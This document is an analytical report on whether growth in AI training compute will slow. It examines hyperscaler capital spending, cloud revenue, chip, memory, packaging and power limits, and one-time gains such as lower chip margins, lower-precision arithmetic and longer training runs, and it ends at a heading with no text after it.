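The companies justify their budgets by pointing to growth in their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The three businesses' combined revenue grew about 56%.

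Managers expect this to continue. Amazon forecasts cloud growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49–50% in the current quarter (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it.

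Cloud revenue is still growing more slowly than capex, which rose about 84% at the same three companies. Some of the difference is a delay, because a data center earns nothing until it opens. Google Cloud's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, but profits don't yet reflect most of the spending because Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years. It spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter, which adds only about $1.4 billion to its costs in each quarter for the next six years. If purchases continue at this rate, these costs will accumulate, and cloud revenue will have to keep growing to cover them.

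Some cloud revenue also depends on the investors who finance the data centers. Microsoft received $10 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the third quarter, about 11% of its sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. OpenAI loses money, so it can sustain such payments only by raising more capital or earning more. If investors withdrew, cloud revenue and the hyperscalers' access to funds could fall at the same time.

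### Compute budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic

A plateau in frontier training spending would appear first in developers' budgets. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 showed no sign of one. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts of data-center capacity by the end of 2026, roughly triple what OpenAI had a year earlier.

Anthropic's compute bill has grown even faster. Earlier reports put it at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, which fits the half-year total in the company's prospectus. By the third quarter it had roughly tripled since the start of the year, and four quarters at that level would cost about $40 billion.

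The company has also committed to much more. In April it signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity, which they will deliver over a number of years. It then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than its entire 2025 compute bill. The Colossus agreement moved existing chips from one developer to another, so it did not depend on rising capex.

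### Weak demand, short supply and scarce finance

When capex falls short of a plan, customers may want less computing than expected, or suppliers may be unable to deliver. Prices and order backlogs help to separate the two explanations:

- If demand is the limit, capacity stands idle. Rental prices fall and backlogs shrink, because customers sign fewer contracts than suppliers fulfil.
- If supply is the limit, customers compete for the available chips. Rental prices rise and backlogs grow, because companies sign contracts faster than they can fulfil them.

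A shortage of finance can make this test misleading. Customers may still want more computing, which keeps rental prices high, but cloud companies can't borrow enough to build it. Chip makers then lose orders, just as they would if demand were weak, so the cost of borrowing has to be checked separately.

In 2026 most of the evidence suggested that compute was in short supply. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% during the year. Google Cloud had a record backlog of $514 billion in the second quarter, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Microsoft's backlog was 73% higher in September than a year earlier, although it had stopped growing over the summer.

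### Leading indicators and how they mislead

Capex guidance covers the rest of the current year and, more vaguely, the year after. In 2026 it was too low at first, with the January total of $640 billion about 12% below the October midpoint. It also excludes projects that other investors pay for. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are finished. Outside investors are due to provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which would not appear in Meta's capex. A company could therefore report flat capex while its computing power continued to grow.

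By the end of September, Alphabet had committed $924 billion to future purchases, along with $152 billion for leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Some of these commitments run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The total is more than five times Alphabet's capex for 2026, but it also covers energy and inventory, and some of Google's TPU chips are for sale to other companies. Orders can also exaggerate demand during a shortage, because buyers may request the same capacity from several suppliers and cancel the surplus later. A sudden cut in commitments would therefore be more informative than a high total.

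Contracts for memory and for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, usually come before chip sales, often by several months or more. A chip company has to secure both before it can deliver a finished product. The value of these contracts can rise just because prices do. Hood expects higher memory and storage costs to add to Microsoft's capex in the first half of 2027. If memory gets more expensive, spending can rise while growth in computing power slows, so the number of units matters more than their value.

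GPU rental prices respond within weeks or months, but they indicate current conditions better than future ones. The price of an older chip normally falls when a faster one arrives, even if demand is strong. The average price across all chips may also change because customers switch to newer models or longer contracts, so the clearest comparison uses the same chip on the same terms. A rise in the price of an old chip is strong evidence of a shortage, but a fall needs other evidence to show that demand has weakened.

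Credit spreads measure how much more interest a company pays than the government on similar debt. They can give warning a year or more ahead, since companies borrow before they build. Oracle's longest-term new bonds paid 3.35 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default cost about $287,000 a year in late October, based on prices in 世界新聞網's *AI燒錢有盡頭？* (2026). The cost of insuring Meta's debt had reached a record, and the rating agency S&P had given Meta a negative outlook.

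Investors may still be willing to lend to a company when its spreads are high. They placed orders for up to $38 billion of Oracle's bonds when it was selling $10 billion. Spreads also depend on each company's existing debts, and Microsoft's were the lowest among the largest technology companies. Wider spreads at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would be a more serious sign for the industry than trouble at Oracle.

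Data-center leases and construction starts give the most advance notice of changes in spending. Meta's leases in Texas and Louisiana, for example, begin in 2028 and 2029. But a missed opening date may have nothing to do with demand. Oracle warned the builder of a site in New Mexico that it might postpone payments if obstacles delayed the project, and a site in Wisconsin was waiting for electricity. The number of data centers opened is also an unreliable signal. Microsoft opened 31 in the second quarter and 24 in the third, which looks like a slowdown only if their size is ignored.

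Canceled leases have already given one false signal of a plateau. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts in the United States. A month later they said it had dropped plans for about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe, and many investors took this as a sign that AI spending was near its peak. But the same analysts found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft's capex reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $45.2 billion a year later, by which time it was short of computing power.

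The last indicator, AI revenue per dollar of compute, affects how much developers can justify spending in the next budget. Anthropic's ratio was 2.5 at the end of March 2026, with annualized revenue of $30 billion and compute costs of about $12 billion a year. By May it had fallen to 1.9, with revenue of about $45 billion and compute costs of $24 billion. The fall is only weak evidence that spending has become less productive, because Anthropic pays for research and new capacity before they bring in customers, so the ratio tends to drop when the company expands. The revenue figures also describe a single moment, while the compute figures cover a whole quarter. A decline that continued for a year after expansion slowed would be much stronger evidence.

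### Microsoft's shortfall in October 2026

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter, nearly 10% less than the roughly $50 billion it had expected. It then cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. At a company of this size, these reductions could easily be taken for the start of a plateau.

Hood gave a different explanation. Microsoft rents some computing power from smaller specialist cloud companies, and several of these contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). The $5 billion forecast cut nearly matches the third-quarter shortfall, which is consistent with Microsoft postponing the spending past the end of the year and leaving its other plans unchanged. Shares in two of its suppliers, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell about 5%, so investors seem to have blamed the suppliers. Another specialist,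 IREN, moved its revenue target into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

The headline growth rate is also misleading. Capex rose 30% on the year, but this figure includes long-term leases, which Microsoft records when they begin. Cash payments for property and equipment rose 103%. About 75% of capex went to short-lived assets, mainly chips and servers, compared with 50% in the same quarter of 2025. Spending on these assets therefore roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The fall in spending on buildings could limit Microsoft's later growth, but one quarter is weak evidence because leases for large sites begin at irregular intervals.

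Prices and revenue support Hood's explanation. Azure's growth accelerated from 43% to 48%, and Microsoft charged more than expected for the use of its better AI models, according to the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026).

Microsoft's order book is less reassuring. New commercial contracts were worth 12% less than a year earlier, because one exceptionally large Azure order had inflated the previous year's total. That order doesn't explain why the backlog stopped growing over the summer. The backlog was $678 billion at the end of June and $677 billion at the end of September, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). If supply had been the only limit, the backlog should have grown.

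On balance, the shortfall looks like a supply problem. New orders may also be weak, but one quarter is not enough to confirm that. The first half of 2027 should be a better test. If the delayed capacity arrives and Microsoft's capex rises as Hood expects, her explanation will have held up. Microsoft is also reviewing its relationships with specialist cloud companies. If it drops contracts while rental prices fall and the backlog shrinks, weak demand will become the more likely explanation.

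## Engineering estimates of chip and power limits

Microsoft's suppliers delivered some computing power late in 2026 even though Microsoft had the money to pay for it. When such shortages are widespread, compute grows only as fast as manufacturers can make chips or utilities can supply electricity. The residual growth rate therefore depends on which input is scarcest:

- If money is scarcest and budgets are flat, compute grows as fast as price-performance, about 1.3x to 1.5x a year.
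- If power is scarcest, the growth factor is that of the power supply multiplied by that of energy efficiency.
- If chips are scarcest, the growth factor is that of chip output, measured as silicon area, multiplied by that of speed per unit of area.

Developers can run short of an input whose supply doubles every year while still having plenty of one whose supply grows 10% a year, because they use only a small part of the second. The slower-growing input starts to limit them once they have used up its spare supply.

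### Counting chips instead of dollars

In a reply to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter with the username romeo proposed a different breakdown of training compute:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced worldwide × share of chips used in the run × training time

The commenter, romeo, is probably Romeo Dean, who worked on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The commenter has described decisions made while writing the scenario, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to it, used the same near-term factors a month earlier.

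| Factor | Growth in the near term | Growth after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of area | 1.35x | 1.2x |
| Chip area produced | 1.65x | 1.3x |
| Share used in one run | 1.5x | 1x |
| Training time | 1x | 1x |
| Product | about 3.4x | 1.56x |

The exact near-term product is 3.34x, close to Nesov's 3.55x.

Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the silicon area. Speed per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35x a year. He assumed manufacturers would double their packaging and memory capacity every year, then lowered his growth rate for chip area to 1.65x a year because newer chips are harder to make. He expected the leading developer's share of world compute to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

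After the slowdown, the share of chips used in one training run stops growing because no developer can keep taking a larger part of the total. Chip output grows more slowly once AI demand has used up the spare capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

The forecast did fairly well in its first year. Dean expected the world to have AI chips equal to 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. The forecast came close partly because it started from a high estimate. Dean put the total a year earlier at 8.5 million, but Epoch AI's estimate that the total tripled in 2025 implies less than 7 million. OpenAI's compute grew a little over 4x in 2025 and the world's grew about 3x, so OpenAI's share rose about 1.4x, slightly less than the 1.5x Dean assumed for the leading developer.

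### Why the two calculations should agree

Estimates of compute growth based on chip supply and on spending describe the same purchases. Spending multiplied by the chip area a dollar buys is the area sold, and price-performance is the area a dollar buys multiplied by speed per unit of area. The two methods must therefore give the same growth rate if a developer's share of the chip area sold is constant.

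We can use this to check the long-run growth estimate of about 1.55x a year that romeo and Nesov agreed on. Spending can grow 1.1x a year while chip output grows 1.3x only if a dollar buys 1.18x as much chip area each year as it did the year before (1.3 ÷ 1.1). The price per unit of area would have to fall about 17-fold from 2028 to 2045.

Neither of them expected such a fall. The split of future hardware gains described earlier, also from romeo, is 1.1x a year for area per dollar and 1.25x a year for speed per unit of area. With spending growth of 1.1x, total growth is 1.5x a year. Nesov doubted that area would get cheaper at all, because chips are becoming more complicated to manufacture. Without that gain, the same calculation gives just under 1.4x. A rate of 1.4x to 1.5x is therefore easier to defend than 1.55x.

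### The leading developers' share of world compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as its share of that total keeps rising. In May 2026, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how much further that share could rise.

Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The leading developers' compute is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than its usual data.

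| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | power capacity that it disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo, and the size of an Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | its two Colossus sites |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statements about its cloud business |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | outside estimates |

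OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the operating total, and all five developers probably used less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. OpenAI's figure could be up to 30% too high if the power capacity it disclosed includes cooling and other overheads.

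If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute between them, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The timing depends on their starting share and on how fast the rest of the industry grows. Starting from 15%, the two companies would need almost six years to reach 80%. If the five leading developers already have 45% and all grow at 4x, they would together reach 80% in two years. World compute may also be growing more slowly now. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 2.6x over a year, and at that rate the two companies would go from 20% to 80% in a little over three years, or by early 2029.

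They may never get that far, because other users have reserved much of the remaining compute under long-term contracts. A developer can rent capacity from a rival, as Anthropic agreed to do with Colossus 1, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, growing their compute 4x a year would require capex to more than double every year. At the 2.7x a year calculated earlier, capex of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that within a few years frontier developers will slow down or come to dominate the industry, perhaps both. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because flat capex would still add chips each year and developers could keep training new models with the compute they have.

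### Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow, to assess whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
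| Chip manufacturing | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Communication delays between and within chips | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be possible, which is 10,000 times its estimate of GPT-4's training compute. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. It did not examine whether anyone would pay for such a run.

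Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used about 27 megawatts during training. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer training by a factor of three. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as the Llama model, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

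Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2030 still looks possible. The largest run would have to grow about 3x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025. Nesov's 2026 series puts the largest model of 2030 at 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, half of Epoch AI's figure, although he counts only the main training phase. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* also finds that the trends can continue until 2030, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

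### Power

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of the power supply now looks too low. Epoch expected AI data centers in the United States to grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 gigawatts in 2030, or 1.47x a year. At that rate, they would have had 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that they had considerably more. OpenAI's disclosures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States. With 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, that gives about 9 to 13 gigawatts for the United States. The study's range for the largest campus, 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, has also proved cautious, since Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 gigawatt in 2026.

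Developers can usually afford the power they need. A gas plant without carbon capture costs around $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they use. Delays are the larger problem. According to the 2024 study, gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and projects wait five years on average to connect to the US grid. Power plants next to the data center avoid some of this delay but can still lead to disputes. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs.

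As hardware becomes more efficient, developers need less power for the same amount of compute. The study used efficiency growth of 1.28x a year, the rate for machine learning GPUs from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4x a year for the best chips. Efficiency at the largest data centers has also grown 1.4x a year since 2024.

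Two assumptions about the power supply then give quite different growth rates for compute:

- If AI takes a growing share of data-center power, as in the 2024 study, its supply grows 1.47x a year and its compute grows 1.9x to 2.1x.
- If AI's supply grows only as fast as data-center power as a whole, which Epoch AI put at 1.1x to 1.3x, its compute grows 1.4x to 1.8x.

The slower rate would apply only once AI uses most data-center power. In 2023 it used about 8%.

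Power could become the tightest limit again before then. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year and chips get 1.4x more efficient each year, each year's new chips will need 1.8x as much power as the previous year's. By OpenAI's ratio, the chips sold in 2025 need roughly 14 gigawatts, so those sold in 2028 would need about 80. At the present US share, almost 60 gigawatts of that would be in the United States, which added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year during the gas boom of 2000 to 2010.

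Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* finds that estimates of past US data-center electricity use broadly agree, and that the uncertainty in forecasts lies in which constraint will determine how much of the projected demand becomes actual use.

### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip needs a logic die that does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the data, and advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of both the world's HBM and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they had to wait for new production lines to get more memory or packaging.

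Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The table shows TSMC's monthly capacity for the type of packaging that most AI chips use, measured in wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are built). The 2026 forecast is from the research firm TrendForce, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Growth is calculated from the midpoint of each range.

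| End of year | Packaging capacity (wafers per month) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–130,000 | 1.8x |

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow 1.3x to 2x a year, and packaging has grown near the top of that range or faster. Multiplying packaging growth of 1.8x to 1.9x by 1.35x for speed per unit of area gives 2.4x to 2.5x, close to the measured growth in new capacity. This calculation ignores the fact that newer chips also take up more packaging area. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce projection that the packaging shortfall would halve during 2026, from about 20% to 10%.

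Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and projects that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

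Memory suppliers are slow to raise output. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and engineers have made little progress in memory density over the past decade. Suppliers can therefore raise output substantially only by building more factories. The chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, has said the shortage could continue until 2030, though a supplier benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts.

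Logic chip production is likely to be the next constraint. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest TPU both use this process. Customers have booked the more advanced 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build.

AI chips can still take advanced wafers from other products, but only for a few years. Suppose AI's use of advanced wafers grows 1.8x a year from 12% of production in 2025, while total production grows 1.15x a year, within the 2024 study's range of 1.05x to 1.2x. AI would then use half of all advanced wafers by about the end of 2028 and all of them by early 2030. After that, AI chip output could grow only as fast as wafer production.

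Dean expected chip output to grow about 1.25x a year once wafers became the limit, and romeo later used 1.3x. Both rates seem high for a period of flat spending. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capex grew 15%. Epoch AI estimated that capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its capex by 50% annually, which it would be unlikely to do if its customers' budgets had stopped growing. If capacity kept growing 8% a year and speed per unit of chip area grew 1.2x, the total computing power of the chips produced would grow only 1.3x a year.

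Fear of a plateau also holds back supply now. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on capital investment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI chips had surged. They remembered the pandemic, when customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers and later left those suppliers with unused factories. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The limits also affect one another. CNAS points out that a cloud company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

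### Growth rates under each limit

The table applies to world compute. A single developer can grow faster while its share is rising.

| Scarcest input | Assumption | Calculation | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | flat budgets | price-performance alone | 1.3–1.5 |
| Money | budgets grow slowly | 1.1 × 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Power | AI's share of data-center power rises | 1.47 × 1.28 to 1.4 | 1.9–2.1 |
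| Power | AI grows with data-center power overall | 1.1 to 1.3 × 1.28 to 1.4 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Chips | packaging and memory are scarce | 1.65 × 1.35 | 2.2 |
| Chips | wafers are scarce, factories expand quickly | 1.25 × 1.35, or 1.3 × 1.2 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Chips | wafers are scarce, factories expand at the old rate | 1.08 × 1.2 | 1.3 |

In late 2026 chips are probably the industry's scarcest input overall, especially memory and the most advanced logic. CNAS finds that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI had predicted, and that chips overtook it in 2026. OpenAI's executives described the same change, although Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Higher rental prices for old GPUs and late deliveries to Microsoft are consistent with a chip shortage. Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

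New capacity is still growing about 2.5x a year despite the chip shortage, well above 1.4x. In one quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs shipped for Google rose about 65%, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. Wei expected TSMC's supply to catch up with demand no earlier than 2027, and the memory shortage may last longer. If budgets stopped rising after that, idle production lines would probably push chip prices down for a time, and growth would then settle near the rate at which price-performance improves. If budgets kept rising, the limited supply of advanced wafers could slow growth to 1.6x or 1.7x a year around 2030.

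## One-time gains that could delay the slowdown

Developers whose budgets have levelled off could still raise training compute for a while without waiting for better hardware. They could pay less for chips, use lower-precision arithmetic, keep chips busier, train for longer or move chips from other work into training. Each is a one-time gain. It multiplies the compute a budget provides, but developers cannot repeat it indefinitely.

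### How much time a gain buys

Suppose compute grows by a factor of g a year on a flat budget. A gain that multiplies compute by k puts developers where they would otherwise have been some years later:

years gained = ln k ÷ ln g

A one-time doubling of training compute equals 2.1 years of growth if hardware improves 1.4x a year, or 1.7 years at 1.49x. If hardware improves more slowly, the doubling equals more years of growth, for example 2.6 years at 1.3x. While compute is still growing 4x a year, the same doubling equals only six months of growth.

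### Lower chip margins

Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The margin on a single B200 chip is higher, at about 80%, based on the production cost and reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The production cost excludes research, so competition could not push prices all the way down to it for long without cutting into the development of new chips.

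In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov put the avoidable margin at no more than about 60% of the cost of a complete training system. Removing a margin of that size would let the same budget buy 2.5 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.4). At 1.4x a year, that gain equals 2.7 years of growth, out of the about 22 years he expected the second 2,000-fold increase to take.

His estimate starts from a cost of about $49,000 per H100: $33,800 for the server, about $10,000 for networking, and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. He then supposes that 90% of the server price is margin, or about $30,000, which is 62% of the total cost.

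Both the 90% and the $5,000 look too favorable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $14 billion, almost a third, is for things other than computing hardware. Figures for the newer Rubin generation from Foxconn, which builds Nvidia's servers, imply a similar split, with server racks making up about 69% of the cost (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). If infrastructure is a third of the total and the margin is 75%, Nesov's calculation gives an avoidable share of about 38%.

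Even that is probably too high, because part of the server price goes to other suppliers. In a breakdown cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage Bernstein found that GPUs make up 39% of data-center capex and that Nvidia's gross profit equals about 29% of capex. Removing all of that profit would multiply compute per dollar by 1.4, the same gain as one year of growth at 1.4x per year.

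A later reply in the LessWrong discussion estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about a quarter of data-center cost, citing $22 billion of Nvidia hardware in a $50 billion data center. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's profit would be a third of the total, so cutting its prices enough to save a quarter of the total would still leave it a margin of around 40%. A quarter is a reasonable guess at how much competition could save, and that saving would delay the slowdown by about ten months.

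### Chips designed in-house

Developers can also avoid Nvidia's margin by using other companies' chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that Google's TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 would. The TPU is about 10% slower at peak, so Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak compute per dollar (0.9 ÷ 0.56), which equals 1.4 years of growth at 1.4x per year. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, so they save only up to 30%, which is worth about nine months after accounting for the TPU's lower speed.

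Bernstein's estimate is lower, at about 19% more racks for the same money if data-center owners used custom chips with margins of around 50%, a gain of half a year. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches and cables around its GPUs, which may explain part of the gap. Neither method removes all the profit, because Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, charges a high margin of its own.

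### Shorter number formats

A developer still training in 16-bit numbers could roughly double its compute by moving to 8-bit ones. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which newer chips support, could at most double compute again.

The real gain would be smaller, because shorter numbers introduce rounding errors and developers keep the most sensitive calculations in longer formats. If half of the original running time cannot be shortened and the other half runs twice as fast, the whole run takes 75% as long. Compute then rises 1.33x, which equals ten months of growth at 1.4x a year, compared with two years for a full doubling. The compute figures may also overstate the gain, because a 4-bit operation counts as one FLOP but can contribute less to training than an 8-bit operation. After the move to 4-bit, number length can be halved only a few more times.

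### Better utilization

Utilization of 40% leaves a theoretical gain of 2.5x, but manufacturers calculate a chip's peak speed from its highest clock frequency, which heat and power limits prevent it from sustaining. Patel and colleagues report that in tests designed to get the most out of each chip, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% of peak and Blackwell reached 70–80%. Raising utilization from 40% to 75% would multiply compute by 1.9, equal to 1.9 years of growth at 1.4x per year, but real training runs are unlikely to match these tests.

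By one estimate, training on Nvidia chips typically uses about 30% of their peak computing power, and Google and Anthropic could reach 40% on TPUs. An improvement from 30% to 40% is equivalent to ten months of growth. Meta achieved 41% with Llama 3, so the best engineering teams may have less to gain.

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that companies would learn to use their existing chips better once they stopped expanding so fast.

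### Longer training runs

Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Epoch also estimates that runs become uneconomic beyond about nine months.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date. If hardware price-performance grows at a continuous rate h and training methods improve at a continuous rate s, then the useful compute from a run of length L is proportional to:

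L × e<sup>−(h + s)L</sup>

The first factor rises with the length of the run, L, while the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. Their product is largest when L = 1 ÷ (h + s).

Epoch AI currently estimates growth of 1.35x a year in price-performance and 3x a year in algorithmic progress (improvements that reach the same capability with less compute). The continuous rates are ln 1.35 = 0.30 and ln 3 = 1.10, so the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The table applies the formula to runs that all finish on the same day.

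| Length of run | Useful compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer loses little by stopping a training run at six months. Runs in Nesov's estimates usually last 3.5 months. Extending one to 8.6 months on the same chips would multiply its FLOP by 2.5, equal to 2.7 years of growth at 1.4x per year. But useful compute would rise only about 1.4x, because the longer run would have to start five months earlier.

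If Epoch AI's trend continues, training time will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is also uncertain, at 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend implies runs of about seven months by late 2026, much longer than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for most state-of-the-art models. If typical runs are still that short, developers can lengthen them by more than the trend suggests.

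*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a LessWrong post, disputes that developers choose the length of a run this way. The post examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a GPU model 2.5 years old, which gave only about half the available price-performance. Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones, as they would if developers were trading hardware quality against run length. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said they did not plan around future chips because hardware improves in large, unpredictable jumps. But the longest run in the sample lasted six months, so the data did not contradict a limit of nine months or more.

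An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to hold while hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates. Competition therefore gives developers a separate reason to keep runs short, and that reason would remain after spending stops rising.

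Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows even if budgets keep rising. If training compute is growing 5x a year and longer runs contribute 1.4x, growth falls to about 3.6x. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run across several sites, but both would add to the budget.

A slowdown in progress would also raise the limit on the length of training runs, because developers would gain less by waiting to start. If algorithmic progress fell to 1.5x a year, the best length would be about 17 months, twice the present estimate.

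### Moving compute into training

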